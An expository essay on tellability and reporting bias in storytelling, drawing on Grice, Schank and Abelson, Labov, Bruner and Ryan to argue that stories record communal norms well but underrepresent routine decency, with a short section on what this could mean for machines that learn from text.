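# Tellability and the missing record of ordinary decency in stories

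## Why ordinary good conduct goes untold, and why that could mislead a reader

Tellability is what makes an event worth telling to a given audience, and most of what people do in a day has very little of it. Suppose a pharmacist serves about two hundred people one day. They wait their turn and pay, a colleague covers the counter over lunch as promised, and a customer who picked up the wrong bag brings it back. One man hands over a forged prescription, panics when she phones the doctor, and runs off without the dog he left outside. At dinner she tells her family about him but not about the other customers, and her family doesn't conclude that the others were forgers too.

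Why do tellers choose the stories they do, and what would someone who knew people only from those stories believe about them? The pharmacist's family has met many honest customers and been honest customers themselves. A reader without that experience would know only about the forger and the dog, and would have no ordinary customers to compare them with.

Routine decency is the easy good conduct that people expect of each other: keeping one's word, paying, helping when asked, telling the truth. Running into a burning house is good conduct too, but nobody expects it. The base rate of an act is how often it happens out of all the occasions when it could. The base rate of forgery in the pharmacist's shop that day was one in two hundred, but the forgery was the only case she mentioned at dinner. This is an example of reporting bias, a gap between how often people mention a thing and how often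 it happens.

*Tellability*, an encyclopaedia entry in The Living Handbook of Narratology, traces the concept's spread from research on conversation to narrative of every sort. Tellability varies with the listener. Harvey Sacks, a pioneer of conversation research, linked it to local news: people tell one set of stories to someone they see every day and another to someone they see once in a while. The linguist William Labov tied it to how rare an event is and how it affects people's needs. Tellability also has an upper limit. Neal Norrick, who also works on conversation, points out that some events are too intimate or too frightening to tell, so a teller's silence does not prove that nothing unusual happened. The pharmacist, for example, may have made a dangerous error that morning and kept it to herself.

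### What a speaker can leave out

The best-known account of why people leave the normal unsaid comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative effort in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. Two of the maxims Grice drew from this concern quantity. Speakers should give as much information as the current purpose needs, and no more. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six.

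Someone who reports that "a woman came in and paid for her tablets" is telling listeners what they already assumed. Grice saw that surplus information can also do harm, because hearers may suppose that the speaker had a particular point in supplying it. He opens his theory with a similar case. A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Taken literally, the last remark means only that the friend has stayed out of prison. But A will wonder why B mentioned it, and may conclude that the friend is likely to give way to temptation or that his colleagues are treacherous. A speaker who reports routine honesty therefore risks casting doubt on it, which is a reason besides tedium to leave it out.

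Grice was unsure about the maxim against saying too much, because excess might merely waste time, or a separate maxim, "be relevant", might already rule it out. The prediction holds in either case, since the speaker still has a reason to leave the customer out. A more serious limit is that Grice framed his maxims as if talk aimed only at the efficient exchange of information, which he conceded was too narrow. The maxims of quantity are therefore a poor guide to what people choose to tell, though they are a good guide to what people omit. Families retell old jokes that inform no one, and the pharmacist doesn't bring up the wholesale price of cough syrup, though it would be news to everyone at her table.

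Grice's argument also rests on routine decency. To explain why speakers follow the maxims, he first gave what he called a dull answer, that people just do behave this way, having learned to as children, and that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. He compared talk to the situation of a driver struggling with a stranded car, who has some expectation that a passer-by will offer help. When people share such expectations, a speaker can safely leave out the honest customers because she knows her hearers will assume they were there.

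### Scripts

The details that hearers fill in have a structure, which researchers first described in detail while trying to make a computer understand stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script, which is shared knowledge of how an everyday situation normally goes, and described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* sketched the restaurant script from the customer's side: go in, find a table, read the menu, order, eat, ask for the check, tip the waitress, pay the cashier, leave. Each step makes the next possible. Many steps can vary (in a cafeteria nobody orders from a waiter), but Schank held that eating and handing over money define the situation.

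One of Schank's example stories is three sentences long. John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless, and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The story mentions the bad hamburger and the complaint but not paying, although paying is half of what makes the place a restaurant in Schank's analysis. Schank argued that a reader who understands the story ends up with the entire restaurant script in mind, filled in with the stated facts and assumptions about the rest, and with a smaller script for complaining attached at the right point.

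Four years later, *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) tested whether people really do share such knowledge. The psychologists first asked students for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but the students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures or describe their frustration at being kept waiting. The researchers then asked instead for a list of about twenty things that people generally do. These answers converged. Thirty-three students described a restaurant meal, and of the 730 actions they mentioned in total, only four were each mentioned by just one student. Paying the bill was among the actions they named most often. Waiting in line and paying the cashier were among the most common actions listed for grocery shopping.

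Bower and colleagues mention the failed first attempt only in passing and give no counts for it, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the rest. The students knew the routine, agreed about it and could recite it when asked, including the decent parts. But when they were asked for a story, even a deliberately dull one, many of them looked for something that had gone wrong or was at least amusing.

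Memory has a similar effect. In later experiments in the series, readers of texts built on a script tended to "remember" ordinary steps that the text had only implied, and they recalled departures from the script that were relevant to a character's goal better than routine steps. So even before getting home, the pharmacist is more likely to remember the forger than the other customers. Telling the story adds to this difference, if Schank and Abelson are right in their later suggestion that telling strengthens stories and makes memories more real.

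None of this misleads a reader who already has the script. But Schank thought that children acquire scripts through repeated experience, and remarked that someone who has never been to a football game has no script for following one. A reader who had never been inside a shop would likewise have no script for paying.

### Aristotle and Burke

The idea that a plot needs something unexpected is very old. Aristotle argued in the *Poetics* that tragedy best arouses pity and fear when events surprise the audience yet follow from one another as cause and effect. He thought even a coincidence works better if it seems designed, as when the statue of Mitys at Argos fell on Mitys's murderer and killed him while he was watching a festival. The audience must therefore see how one event led to another, which requires some idea of how things usually go.

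Aristotle also said that the poet's business is to describe what may happen, meaning how a certain type of person would speak or act "according to the law of probability or necessity". This is a conditional claim about human conduct. A tragedy might be entirely right about what a proud king would do on learning a terrible fact, yet give no indication of how many kings ever learn one. The Living Handbook of Narratology cautions that Aristotle was writing about a single genre of drama, so his advice cannot simply become a general theory of what is worth telling.

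The American critic Kenneth Burke is usually cited as the second forerunner, though the credit is slightly misplaced. Burke (1945), in *A Grammar of Motives*, argued that any full statement about why people do things answers five questions: what took place (act), where and when (scene), who did it (agent), by what means (agency) and why (purpose). The psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that a story worth telling breaks an expectation its audience takes for granted, repeatedly credited Burke with a further ingredient, "Trouble", meaning a mismatch between two of the five. Althouse and Anderson, in *Trouble with a Capital T*, searched Burke's book and his earlier discussions of the five terms and did not find it. They wrote to Bruner and concluded that the idea probably came up in conversation between him and Burke, over coffee, decades before. Burke had published a nearly opposite principle,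 that acts and agents should be consistent with their scenes. Bruner contributed the idea that a story arises where that consistency fails.

Trouble in Bruner's sense does not require anyone to be wicked. His examples include Don Quixote, whose chivalrous deeds do not suit the world in which he performs them. Althouse and Anderson imagine a guest who wears a bathrobe and hair curlers to a formal church wedding, which is also trouble in this sense.

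### Three claims that come apart

Readers of this literature can move quickly from a modest thesis to a bleak one through three claims: (a) stories need some departure from the expected; (b) the departure must be conflict or wrongdoing; and (c) decency is therefore absent from stories. The evidence so far supports (a), though as a strong tendency more than a law. Sacks showed that people make stories out of quite ordinary events, and Elinor Ochs and Lisa Capps, who studied everyday storytelling, describe partners who, when grilled about their day, recount it reluctantly and without embellishment. Such accounts are low in tellability, and people usually give them only when asked.

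A story needs a departure from the ordinary, but that departure need not involve conflict or wrongdoing. Aristotle already rejected part of this demand, since his ideal tragic hero comes to grief through "some error or frailty" and not through vice. Modern definitions of a narrative event do not require conflict either. *Narrativity* (Abbott, 2011) sets out the criteria of the narratologist Wolf Schmid, who defines an event as a non-trivial change of state that really occurs, and reaches completion, in the world of the story. A change is more eventful if it is relevant, unpredictable, irreversible and unlikely to be repeated, and if its effects last. A stranger's gift of a kidney meets all these criteria without involving a villain, while paying for groceries meets almost none. Schmid's criteria therefore exclude routine decency and routine selfishness alike, but admit heroic kindness. Most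 departures in actual stories may still be quarrels and crimes, but that would reflect what tellers prefer, and only counting could establish it.

Even if every story turned on a crime, decency would not be absent from stories. The linguist Livia Polanyi observed that to describe the violation of a norm, a teller has to give at least a minimal account of the norm. To understand the pharmacist's anecdote, a listener has to know that prescriptions are supposed to be genuine and that a pharmacist who has doubts will check. The anecdote also includes her own conscientiousness and the doctor's help in answering her call. Routine decency remains in the background of stories, in what the plot presupposes and in how minor characters behave.

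An attentive stranger could learn from the anecdote that people ought to present honest prescriptions, but not that 199 out of 200 did so that day. Stories may therefore be fairly good evidence of a community's rules but bad evidence of how well its members keep them. A reader who confuses the two could come to understand human morality well and still think poorly of how people behave.

### Readers that are machines

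Until there were computers, this stranger was a philosopher's invention, because every actual reader had also lived among people. Schank and Abelson's program had never eaten in a restaurant, so its designers supplied the restaurant script themselves. A language model, a system that learns to predict text, isn't given a handwritten script for each situation in life. It learns about people largely from the enormous amount of text they have written, including fiction. But some of that text isn't narrative. Manuals, etiquette guides and statistical tables describe routine behavior explicitly, much as Bower's students did when asked for a list, so tellability alone doesn't imply that a model will represent people as worse than they are.

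Some researchers have proposed that machines could learn human values from stories. Stories show much about what a community admires and condemns, but people have the least reason to narrate the conduct they most take for granted. A machine that learned from their stories would have to infer much of that conduct from what the tellers assumed their listeners already knew.

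## Labov's recorded stories: which events are worth telling

Labov's theory of storytelling began as a by-product of his research on how people speak. In the 1960s he was recording residents of New York's Lower East Side and South Harlem, and he wanted to capture the speech they used among friends. People tend to tidy up their speech for an interviewer, so he had to observe how they talk when nobody is observing them, a problem he called the observer's paradox. In *Some Further Steps in Narrative Analysis* (1997), he reported that the best of his partial remedies was to ask people for stories from their own lives. One of his questions was about danger of death, and people answered with stories of stabbings and narrow escapes. He then had to work out how such stories were built.

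Labov and Waletzky (1967) made the first attempt in *Narrative analysis*, defining a narrative by its grammar, as a report of past events in clauses that follow the order of the events. Johnstone (2016), in *'Oral versions of personal experience'*, a survey of Labov's work on stories, gives an example. "I punched this boy and he punched me" describes a different fight from "this boy punched me and I punched him". Two such clauses make a minimal narrative, but a fully developed one has up to six parts.

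### The parts of a story

Johnstone illustrates the parts with a story she recorded from an American woman whose car skidded in the snow. The woman opens with an abstract, a clause or two in which she sums up the story and claims the right to tell it, by saying "I'll tell you about the lesser of the two evils." In the orientation she sets the scene. It was the first week of December, a light wet snow was falling, and she and Grandma were chatting as they drove away from the hospital at thirty or forty miles an hour. The complicating action is the sequence of events. The car slid, she touched the brake, and they went up a six-foot embankment, came down again and spun round. In the resolution the car has stopped and Grandma is unhurt. The coda, which returns everyone to the present, is that the fender had to be replaced.

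The sixth part, evaluation, can appear anywhere in a story. Labov defined it as information about what an event means for human needs and desires, and tellers use it to show why the audience should care. Labov and Waletzky also used it to explain why tellers spend so many clauses on things that did not happen, might have happened or could not be done. They argued that tellers show how much an event matters by comparing it with an alternative that did not happen. Jacob Schissel, a New York postman, ended his story about his brother sticking a knife in his head with the doctor's remark that a little more and Schissel would have been dead. Labov (1972), in *The transformation of experience in narrative syntax*, studied stories from children, adolescents and adults in Harlem, and found that clauses about unreal events become much more frequent with age. Bruner later credited Labov with seeing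 that a narrative has to convey both what happened and why it is worth telling.

The story of the skid includes a good deal of routine decency. The driver thinks first of Grandma and asks her three times whether she is all right. Neighbours notice the damage to the car, and a policeman goes back with the driver to find the missing licence plate and check on a fence she thinks she may have hit. Few people would tell a story about a driver who went back to check on a fence. Johnstone contrasts this story with those she collected from men, which were more often about contests in which the teller acted alone. The amount of help in a story may therefore depend on who tells it.

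### Holding the floor

Someone who tells a long story risks the reply "So what?" Labov first thought of reportability, his word for tellability, as whatever makes a story interesting enough to prevent that reply. But he could find no absolute standard of interest, so he turned to Sacks's work on how people take turns in conversation. Speakers normally can't control who will be talking two or three turns later. Someone who begins a story is in effect asking to get the turn back whenever a listener speaks, until the story is over. In 1997, Labov defined a reportable event as one that justifies this arrangement.

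Whether an event is worth telling depends on the company. Labov remarks in *Ordinary events* that almost any event will do at a family dinner, but very few will do before a committee of Congress. Even a death is not always reportable. When Macbeth hears that his wife has died, he replies that "there would have been time for such a word", and Labov explains that her death was not reportable just then because so much else was pressing on him.

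Labov defines the most reportable event in a story as the one that is rarest and matters most to what the people involved need and want. This goes further than a definition based on what audiences will tolerate, which doesn't explain why they tolerate it. He describes reportability as the joint product of rarity and importance, though he gives no units for either and no rule for events that are rare but unimportant, or important but common.

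Much ordinary good conduct fails Labov's test only because it is common, even when a lot depends on it. A driver who keeps to her own side of the road has a large effect on the needs of everyone coming the other way, because they could die if she didn't. But drivers do this all day, and nobody goes home and talks about it.

Labov adds that events involving death, sex or moral indignation are almost always highly reportable, whatever the audience. If he is right about indignation, an outrageous act may be more reportable than an equally rare kindness. However, he gives no count to support his claim, and an act of kindness can also involve life or death.

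Rare events are also harder to believe. Labov called this the reportability paradox: the more reportable an event is, the less credible it is. Someone who tells a serious story and is not believed loses standing and may find it harder to get a hearing next time, so the teller of an extraordinary event has to work to make it believable. The pharmacist has the opposite problem with her honest customers, because her family would believe stories about them but not want to hear them.

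Labov presents the paradox as a theorem derived from his definitions. He did not measure it, and he admits that the study of narrative "rarely allows us to prove anything". By his own account, his most important evidence was how audiences reacted when he retold the stories. The inverse relation can only be a tendency, because a trusted speaker or physical evidence can make a very unlikely event easy to believe.

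### A cut throat in Buenos Aires

To make the unlikely event credible, the teller explains how it came about. Labov set out the method as a rule that a teller applies again and again:

1. Choose the most reportable event, e₀.
2. Find an earlier event, e₋₁, that caused it and so answers the question "How did that happen?"
3. Ask the same question about e₋₁, and continue until the question would be silly, because the only answer is that this is what people usually do.

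The teller has now found the orientation and can tell the events forwards from there. Labov concedes that he has no direct evidence that tellers go through these steps. He infers them from his definitions and from the structure of the finished stories.

Labov's favourite example is a twelve-line story that Harold Shambaugh, a thirty-one-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, told him in 1970. Shambaugh was drinking with his shipmates in a bar in South America when a Norwegian sailor came over and kept complaining that Shambaugh was sitting with his woman. Shambaugh turned round, shoved him and told him to go away. The next thing he knew, he was lying on the floor covered in blood, and somebody was saying, "Don't move your head. Your throat's cut." When Labov retells the story, about a third of any audience gasps at that point.

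The sailor was able to cut Shambaugh's throat because Shambaugh had turned his back on him. Shambaugh had turned his back because he had rejected the sailor's complaint and had nothing more to say, and he had rejected it because he thought it was baseless. The teller never explains why the sailor complained. Before the complaint, there are only some sailors drinking in port, which needs no explanation. The behaviour in an orientation is therefore what the teller regards as normal, whether or not it is especially good.

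The Norwegian sailor would have started the story somewhere else. Joe Dignall, a young man in Liverpool, told Labov how such fights begin. Men leave their girlfriends sitting with friends while they stand at the bar, and a stranger chats to one of the women and buys her drinks. When her boyfriend objects, the stranger tells him to push off. If something like this happened in Buenos Aires, the sailor may have had a reasonable complaint. Labov returned to the case in "Where Should I Begin?", his chapter in *Telling stories* (Schiffrin, De Fina and Nylund, 2010), where he argues that the choice of starting point affects who gets blamed more than anything else does.

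Shambaugh also left a killing out of his story. When Labov questioned him afterwards, he said that one of his shipmates had hit the Norwegian with a heavy oak chair and killed him, without meaning to. A killing is surely rarer and more consequential than a wound that missed the jugular vein. The omission doesn't contradict Labov's definition, which only ranks the events inside a narrative and so can't predict which events a person will decide to tell. A literal reader, who took the twelve lines as a fair sample of what happened in the bar, would learn of one violent sailor instead of two. The unnamed man who told Shambaugh to keep his head still gets only two short sentences, so the same reader would hardly notice him.

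### Ellen Laidlaw's mother

Nobody does anything wrong in the story that Labov analyses in *Ordinary events*. The linguist Ronald Macaulay recorded it in Scotland in 1978. The teller was Ellen Laidlaw, a coalman's daughter aged sixty-nine, and the story took place while her mother was nursing her father through his last illness. One exceptionally fine afternoon, her mother settled him in a basket chair in the garden and took the bus to the shops. She came back on the same bus. The conductress said she couldn't have got much, and she replied that she didn't like the idea of leaving him too long.

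At home she saw that the chair was empty and assumed he had gone in because of the heat. He was lying on the settee. She was a tidy woman, so she took off her coat, hung it up and put away her shopping bag. It was too early for a meal, so she decided to ask if he would like a coffee. She made the coffee, went through and shook him, and he dropped off the settee in front of her. Laidlaw says the woman's mind "just broke".

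Labov takes the fall as the most reportable event and traces it back in six steps to the fine weather. The steps explain how a wife came to find her husband dead, but not why he died. His own movements are missing, because Laidlaw tells events only as her mother learned of them. Several of the mother's acts are not part of this chain, and Labov asks why they are in the story.

| What the wife does | Is it a link in the causal chain? | Effect in the story |
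|---|---|---|
| Settles her husband in the garden | Yes | Shows her care for him |
| Shops quickly and takes the same bus back | Yes | Excuses her absence |
| Tells the conductress she dislikes leaving him long | No | Excuses her absence |
| Assumes the heat has driven him indoors | Yes | Excuses her for not worrying |
| Hangs up her coat and puts away her bag | No | Delays the discovery |
| Decides to offer him coffee | Yes | Shows her care for him |
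| Makes the coffee and goes through | No | Delays the discovery |
| Shakes him to ask if he wants it | Yes | Leads to the discovery |

Labov is not quite consistent about the coffee. He lists making it as a link in the causal chain, but later says it only carries out her decision and causes nothing. The second view seems better, since she could have gone straight to her husband and asked.

The conversation on the bus could also be cut without breaking the chain of events. It is there because a listener might blame the wife for leaving a dying man alone. It helps that she says she was concerned, but Labov thinks the conductress is the stronger witness because she is an outsider and comments unprompted on how quickly the wife shopped. She would have had nothing to comment on if the trip had been ordinary and unhurried.

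The coat and the bag, by contrast, delay the action, much as a film director may follow someone unlocking a door or preparing a meal so that the audience senses something terrible is coming. Laidlaw could have added any number of such acts, and Labov imagines her mother pulling her arms out of the sleeves one at a time. These details also make the wife's position worse, because nobody knows when her husband died. If he died while she was out, her tidiness harmed no one, but if he was still alive when she came in, she might have used those minutes to call an ambulance or at least be with him.

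Laidlaw's story has twenty-six clauses, and only the last three deal with the fall and its effect on her mother. The rest are about a sunny afternoon, a bus ride, an empty chair, a coat and a cup of coffee. Routine decency takes up much of the story, but it is the background to the death. The wife presumably looked after her husband just as well on other afternoons, but nobody recorded a story about those.

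The background is also not a neutral sample of how people behave. Laidlaw was a loving daughter defending her mother, and Labov calls stories like hers integrating because the teller plays down everyone's guilt. In what he calls polarizing stories, the teller's side keeps to the community's rules and the opponent breaks them. *The Language of Life and Death* (Labov, 2013) describes tellers who stay true to the facts while showing themselves in the best possible light and changing the listener's view of who is to blame. Stories may therefore make the teller's friends look better than they are, and strangers worse.

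Conflict is usually the main event of a story, but it can also be the background. Melinda, a Philadelphia woman, told Labov about her father Frank and his best friend Ray, who stopped speaking after Ray's dog bit her sister. About thirty years later, Ray woke from knee surgery and told his wife he had dreamed that Frank came to him and said to let bygones be bygones. She replied that Frank had died that day. Labov admits that a falling-out between best friends is not an orientation in his usual sense, because listeners will want to know how it came about. Still, the quarrel is the background in this story, and listeners remember the strange coincidence and the act of forgiveness.

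### The trouble with asking for danger

In these recordings, a speaker asked about a time he nearly died will describe something rare and consequential, because that was the question. His answer is good evidence of how people build such a story, but it can't show that people left to themselves prefer to tell such events. Labov also selected the most serious material. *The narrative view of death and life* (Labov, 2013), the closing chapter of his book, says that the book centres on the end of life and how speakers deal with it. He had argued in 1997 that this focus would not narrow the theory, because tellers practise their techniques in casual stories and test them in grave ones. That may be true of technique, but it doesn't show which events people tell in everyday conversation.

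The sociologist Schegloff (1997), in *"Narrative Analysis" Thirty Years Later*, objected to the interviews themselves. People usually tell stories to do something, such as complain, boast, tease or excuse themselves, and their listeners' reactions shape the story. Schegloff found no words from the listener during or after the stories in Labov and Waletzky's examples, and no silences or hesitations. The only interaction was the interviewer's question, which worked like the stimulus in an experiment. He suspected that this had affected the results. Tellers may have summed up the point of their stories because the interviewer had asked for a story with a point. In ordinary conversation, tellers often leave the summing-up to the listener, and when they do it themselves, it can be a sign that the listener is not responding well.

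Schegloff's own example is a phone call between two students, Hyla and Nancy, who are going to the theatre that evening. Nancy asks how Hyla heard about the play, and whether it was from the paper. She hasn't asked for a story, let alone one about a brush with death, but Hyla starts a short answer, abandons it, and tells a story that fills two pages of transcript. The story begins with Hyla looking through the listings the week before her birthday.

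Labov conceded in a 1997 article that his interviewers were unusually good listeners and that the stories they heard were close to monologues. But he maintained that people also tell long, uninterrupted stories in ordinary conversation. Johnstone reports that he repeated in 2013 that such "big" stories are neither uncommon nor unnatural. She adds that he and Waletzky never claimed their model would fit every kind of narrative equally well. In her view, the finding that stories differ from one setting to another supports Labov's basic idea that a story's form depends on what the teller needs it to do.

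Both sides can be right about structure, since a teller who has to hold an audience unaided may need an abstract and an evaluation that friends chatting can do without. Schegloff's objection is more damaging on the choice of events. If people tell stories to get something done, their purpose helps determine whose good conduct they include. Someone making a complaint has to describe another person's bad behaviour, but someone making an excuse has to show that she behaved well herself, including in details as small as which bus she caught.

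### Outcomes that never happened

The narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan starts from the structure of the plot. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Baroni summarises Ryan's 1991 argument that tellability depends on how rich a plot is in possibilities that exist only in the characters' minds, including their plans, wishes, fears and false beliefs. Even if a character gets exactly what he wanted, the story is worth telling because he might not have. Ryan writes that some events make better stories than others because they project "a wider variety of ...".

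Baroni takes his example, and his title, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. A spy in wartime England has to tell his German masters that the British artillery is at a town called Albert. He finds a man named Albert in the telephone book and murders him, so that the newspapers will print the name. The reader knows early that the spy has a plan, but not what it is, and imagines several possible outcomes while following him.

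Ryan's idea overlaps with Labov's account of evaluation, since both depend on comparing what happened with what did not. Labov treats the comparison as a way of showing that an event matters, whereas for Ryan the unrealised possibilities are what make the plot tellable. Her idea explains the middle of Laidlaw's story rather well. While the wife hangs up her coat, she believes her husband is resting, and she plans to bring him coffee, which could happen only if he were still alive. Ryan's idea has more trouble explaining why people would tell the story of a man killed by lightning on a golf course. Nobody planned or feared the strike, so it offers few unrealised possibilities, but the other players will certainly talk about it.

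The two theories also differ over decency. Suppose the pharmacist's customer who left with the wrong bag had opened it, found tablets he could sell for a month's rent, and sat at the bus stop for an hour before taking them back. Returning the bag would be no less common, and its effect on the rightful owner would be the same. By Ryan's standard, however, it would be a much better story, because he had imagined keeping the tablets and might have done so, whereas the customers who simply paid never thought of doing anything else.

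The pharmacist still couldn't tell this story unless the customer confessed. Labov found that people describing their own experiences tell events only as they saw them at the time, and she saw only a man returning a bag. A novelist could follow him to the bus stop and describe his thoughts. Honest acts that someone struggled to do may therefore be easier to find in fiction than in conversation, though neither Labov nor Ryan counted them.

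## Bruner: a story needs a broken expectation

Labov's chain of causes stops at behaviour that needs no explanation, such as sailors drinking in port. Bruner's theory starts from that kind of behaviour. *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (Bruner, 1991) lists ten features of narrative and calls the fifth "canonicity and breach". The canonical is what people in a culture assume will happen in a given situation, and Bruner's example was Schank and Abelson's restaurant script. A recital of that script describes events in order and includes people who act to get what they want, but Bruner thought it would be "pointless" as a story. To be worth telling, a story has to depart from a script its audience already knows.

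Expectation adds something to Labov's criteria of rarity and importance. People would pass a banknote with no serial number round the table, because they expect a banknote to have one. Nobody describes the serial number on a banknote they got in their change, even though it is unique. Importance can't explain the difference, because a missing number would hardly affect anyone's needs either.

In *The Reality of Fiction*, Bruner (2005) later set out the steps of a story. It begins with an ordinary state of affairs, something upsets it, and the characters try to cope. In the resolution they restore the old state or arrive at a new one, and a moral may follow. One of his examples is Joseph Conrad's "The Secret Sharer", about a young captain on his first command. The captain gives his crew a night's sleep before they sail and keeps watch himself. He notices a ladder left hanging over the side,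 goes to pull it up, and finds a man in the water holding on to the other end. He hides the man in his cabin, and later sails dangerously close to the shore so that the man can swim ashore.

Bruner treats the captain's watch as part of the routine that the swimmer breaks. But captains do not normally keep watch at anchor, and Conrad's captain realises that the ladder is still out because he sent everyone to bed. He wonders whether it is wise to interfere with a ship's routine, even out of kindness. The first departure from the script is therefore his considerate act of sending the crew to bed.

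### Finding a reason

In *Acts of Meaning* (1990), Bruner connected stories with what he called folk psychology, a culture's shared understanding of why people act as they do. Folk psychology deals easily with normal behaviour. When somebody departs from the norm, people use a story to make sense of the departure by finding a reason in somebody's mind, such as a belief, a wish or a mistake.

Suppose a man pays for his groceries, takes them to his car, comes back and pays again. The cashier will want to know why. He explains that the till missed a bottle of whisky the week before, and that he noticed only when he read the receipt at home. Now his behaviour makes sense, and the cashier has a story to tell. If he had paid once and she had asked him why, he could only have said that he was buying groceries.

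His reason does not make his return inevitable. Another man might have found the same mistake, kept quiet and enjoyed the whisky. Bruner argued that because characters always have some choice of this kind, narratives can't supply causal explanations and only help an audience interpret what a character did. In practice his account is close to Labov's, though the two seem to disagree. Labov's tellers trace each event to an earlier one that caused it, but many of these links depend on what somebody thought. Ellen Laidlaw's mother, for example, assumed that her husband had gone in out of the heat, so she didn't worry about the empty chair.

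A reason can explain an act without excusing it. The pharmacist's family might guess that the forger was an addict, or that he was in debt to one. Either guess would make him easier to understand, but the prescription would still be forged. Bruner thought a story could leave its trouble unresolved, as long as the audience could make sense of it.

Joan Lucariello, a psychologist who worked with Bruner, tested whether a departure from the normal prompts children to look for reasons, in an experiment Bruner describes in *Acts of Meaning*. She told kindergarten children a story about a birthday party. The ordinary version had presents and candles to blow out. In the odd versions the birthday girl was unhappy, for example, or poured water on the candles. Another story, about a cousin of the same age coming to play, also had plain and slightly odd versions. The experimenter then asked the children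 about what had happened.

The odd birthday parties drew about ten times as many elaborations from the children as the ordinary one did. One child explained that the girl was unhappy because she had forgotten what day it was and didn't have the right dress to wear. Another described a quarrel with her mother. When the experimenter asked why the girl at the ordinary party was happy, the children could say only that it was her birthday, and some just shrugged. The odd versions of the cousin's visit drew about four times as many elaborations as the plain one. The smaller difference makes sense because a birthday party follows a much stricter programme than a cousin's visit, so an odd event can break more expectations.

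The children were answering an adult's questions, so the experiment can't show what they would have chosen to talk about at home. But the experimenter also asked about the happy girl, and the children said almost nothing. The odd versions also got them talking without a villain. Being sad at your own party isn't wrong, and the children explained it with a mix-up over dates or a family quarrel.

### Emily's Friday

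Children have to learn what normally happens before they can notice an exception. Bruner and Lucariello studied recordings of a girl called Emily, who talked to herself in her crib between the ages of twenty-two and thirty-three months. Hyvärinen (2016) recounts in *Expectations and experientiality* that Emily at first told only what was regular and proper in her small world. In one monologue she went through a whole Friday. According to her mother, it was a suitable sort of day rather than a particular Friday, and in it events followed each other as they should and people felt and acted appropriately. Bruner and Lucariello thought her achievement could almost be called "a triumph of ordinariness".

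Hyvärinen cites the psychologist Katherine Nelson, who edited the book on Emily's monologues, for the finding that children usually don't learn to tell about exceptions until they are five or six. Lucariello's kindergarten children were near that age and could already explain an exception when an adult supplied one.

Emily was only one child, and what children say aloud doesn't show everything they know. Her account of Friday also fits poorly with Bruner's rule that a tale must depart from a script, since it follows the script throughout. The narratologist Monika Fludernik could still count it as a narrative, because she requires a human experiencer but no plot. Bruner might answer that it isn't worth telling, but Emily evidently thought it was. She was alone, so nobody could ask her "So what?", and the routine was still news to her. A two-year-old has lived through only about a hundred Fridays,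 while adults find them too familiar to recount.

Adults share Emily's interest in normal life when they move to a new country or start a new job. For a few weeks, they may come home and describe how everybody there eats lunch.

### Surprises that everyone expects

People also learn the usual exceptions. Bruner observed that breaches are often as conventional as the scripts they break, citing the betrayed wife, the cuckolded husband and the fleeced innocent. An audience that meets a trusting widow and a charming investment adviser in the first scene will probably expect the adviser to cheat her out of her savings. Some stories fit a familiar pattern so closely that people interpret them automatically. Bruner called this "narrative banalization" and compared it to a computer running on its default settings.

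Experienced audiences therefore expect different things from life and from stories. Someone watching a detective drama may immediately suspect the helpful neighbour, yet still trust her own neighbour to water her plants. She can keep the two apart because she has known real neighbours. A reader who knew people only through stories would have only the expectations that stories taught, and might be surprised by a financial adviser who invested a widow's money safely and reported to her every year.

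Even readers with plenty of experience carry lessons from stories into life. Bruner and the lawyer Anthony Amsterdam taught a seminar in New York in which fifteen first-year students read two versions of *Antigone*, by Sophocles and Jean Anouilh. Antigone buries her brother against the orders of her uncle, King Creon, who condemns her to death. Her fiancé and his mother then kill themselves. When the students wrote about what had gone wrong, some put the disaster down to human nature, as familiar in their own day as in ancient Thebes. Others concluded that liberty and security are almost incompatible in any state in troubled times. Bruner was pleased that they moved so easily between literature and life. This is an anecdote from a class in which he encouraged them to do so, but it shows intelligent people drawing general conclusions from one exceptionally unlucky family.

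A familiar pattern can also change what an innocent detail seems to mean. Bruner pointed out that when a story requires a betrayal, an ordinary event can look like one, and he thought this was why circumstantial evidence was so dangerous in court. Suppose a husband comes home late twice in a week, buys a new shirt and stops leaving his phone on the kitchen table. In a story about a betrayed wife, the audience takes these as clues because it has seen this sort of husband before, though he might equally be planning a party for her. An audience that expects a betrayal may therefore misread some of the little routine decency that tellers leave in.

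Tellers can break an expectation by how they tell a story, as well as by what happens in it. Bruner quotes the critic Tzvetan Todorov's view that an inventive storyteller's task is less to devise new plots than to make familiar ones uncertain. He traces the idea to the linguist Roman Jakobson, who illustrated it with an Armenian riddle: "What hangs in the drawing room and is green?" The answer is a herring, which somebody has painted green to make the riddle harder. A gifted enough teller could presumably make a story about a woman paying for her tablets uncertain too, though few people try this in everyday conversation.

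### A contradiction and a repair

Hyvärinen values Bruner's theory but finds a contradiction in it. In *Acts of Meaning*, Bruner says that folk psychology is organised as narrative rather than as a set of concepts, but also that people construct narratives only when somebody violates one of folk psychology's beliefs. If both statements are true, people's knowledge of normal life takes the form of narrative, yet nobody constructs a narrative until something abnormal happens.

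Bruner could try to answer this objection by using "narrative" loosely, for any sequence of events that involves people. Hyvärinen notes that when Bruner describes the structure of narrative, he offers little more than sequence. In that sense, knowledge about restaurants is narrative, because ordering comes before eating and eating before paying. But then people can produce narratives without a breach, as Bower's students did dozens of times when they listed what usually happens. If a narrative has to include a breach, as Bruner says elsewhere, the students' lists were not narratives, and neither is the knowledge they came from.

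Bruner's 1991 article also contains both halves of the contradiction. He says that scripts are a necessary background for narratives but do not make a narrative by themselves. Ten pages later he says that people's shared beliefs about what others are like, and how to get on with them, are mainly organised as narratives.

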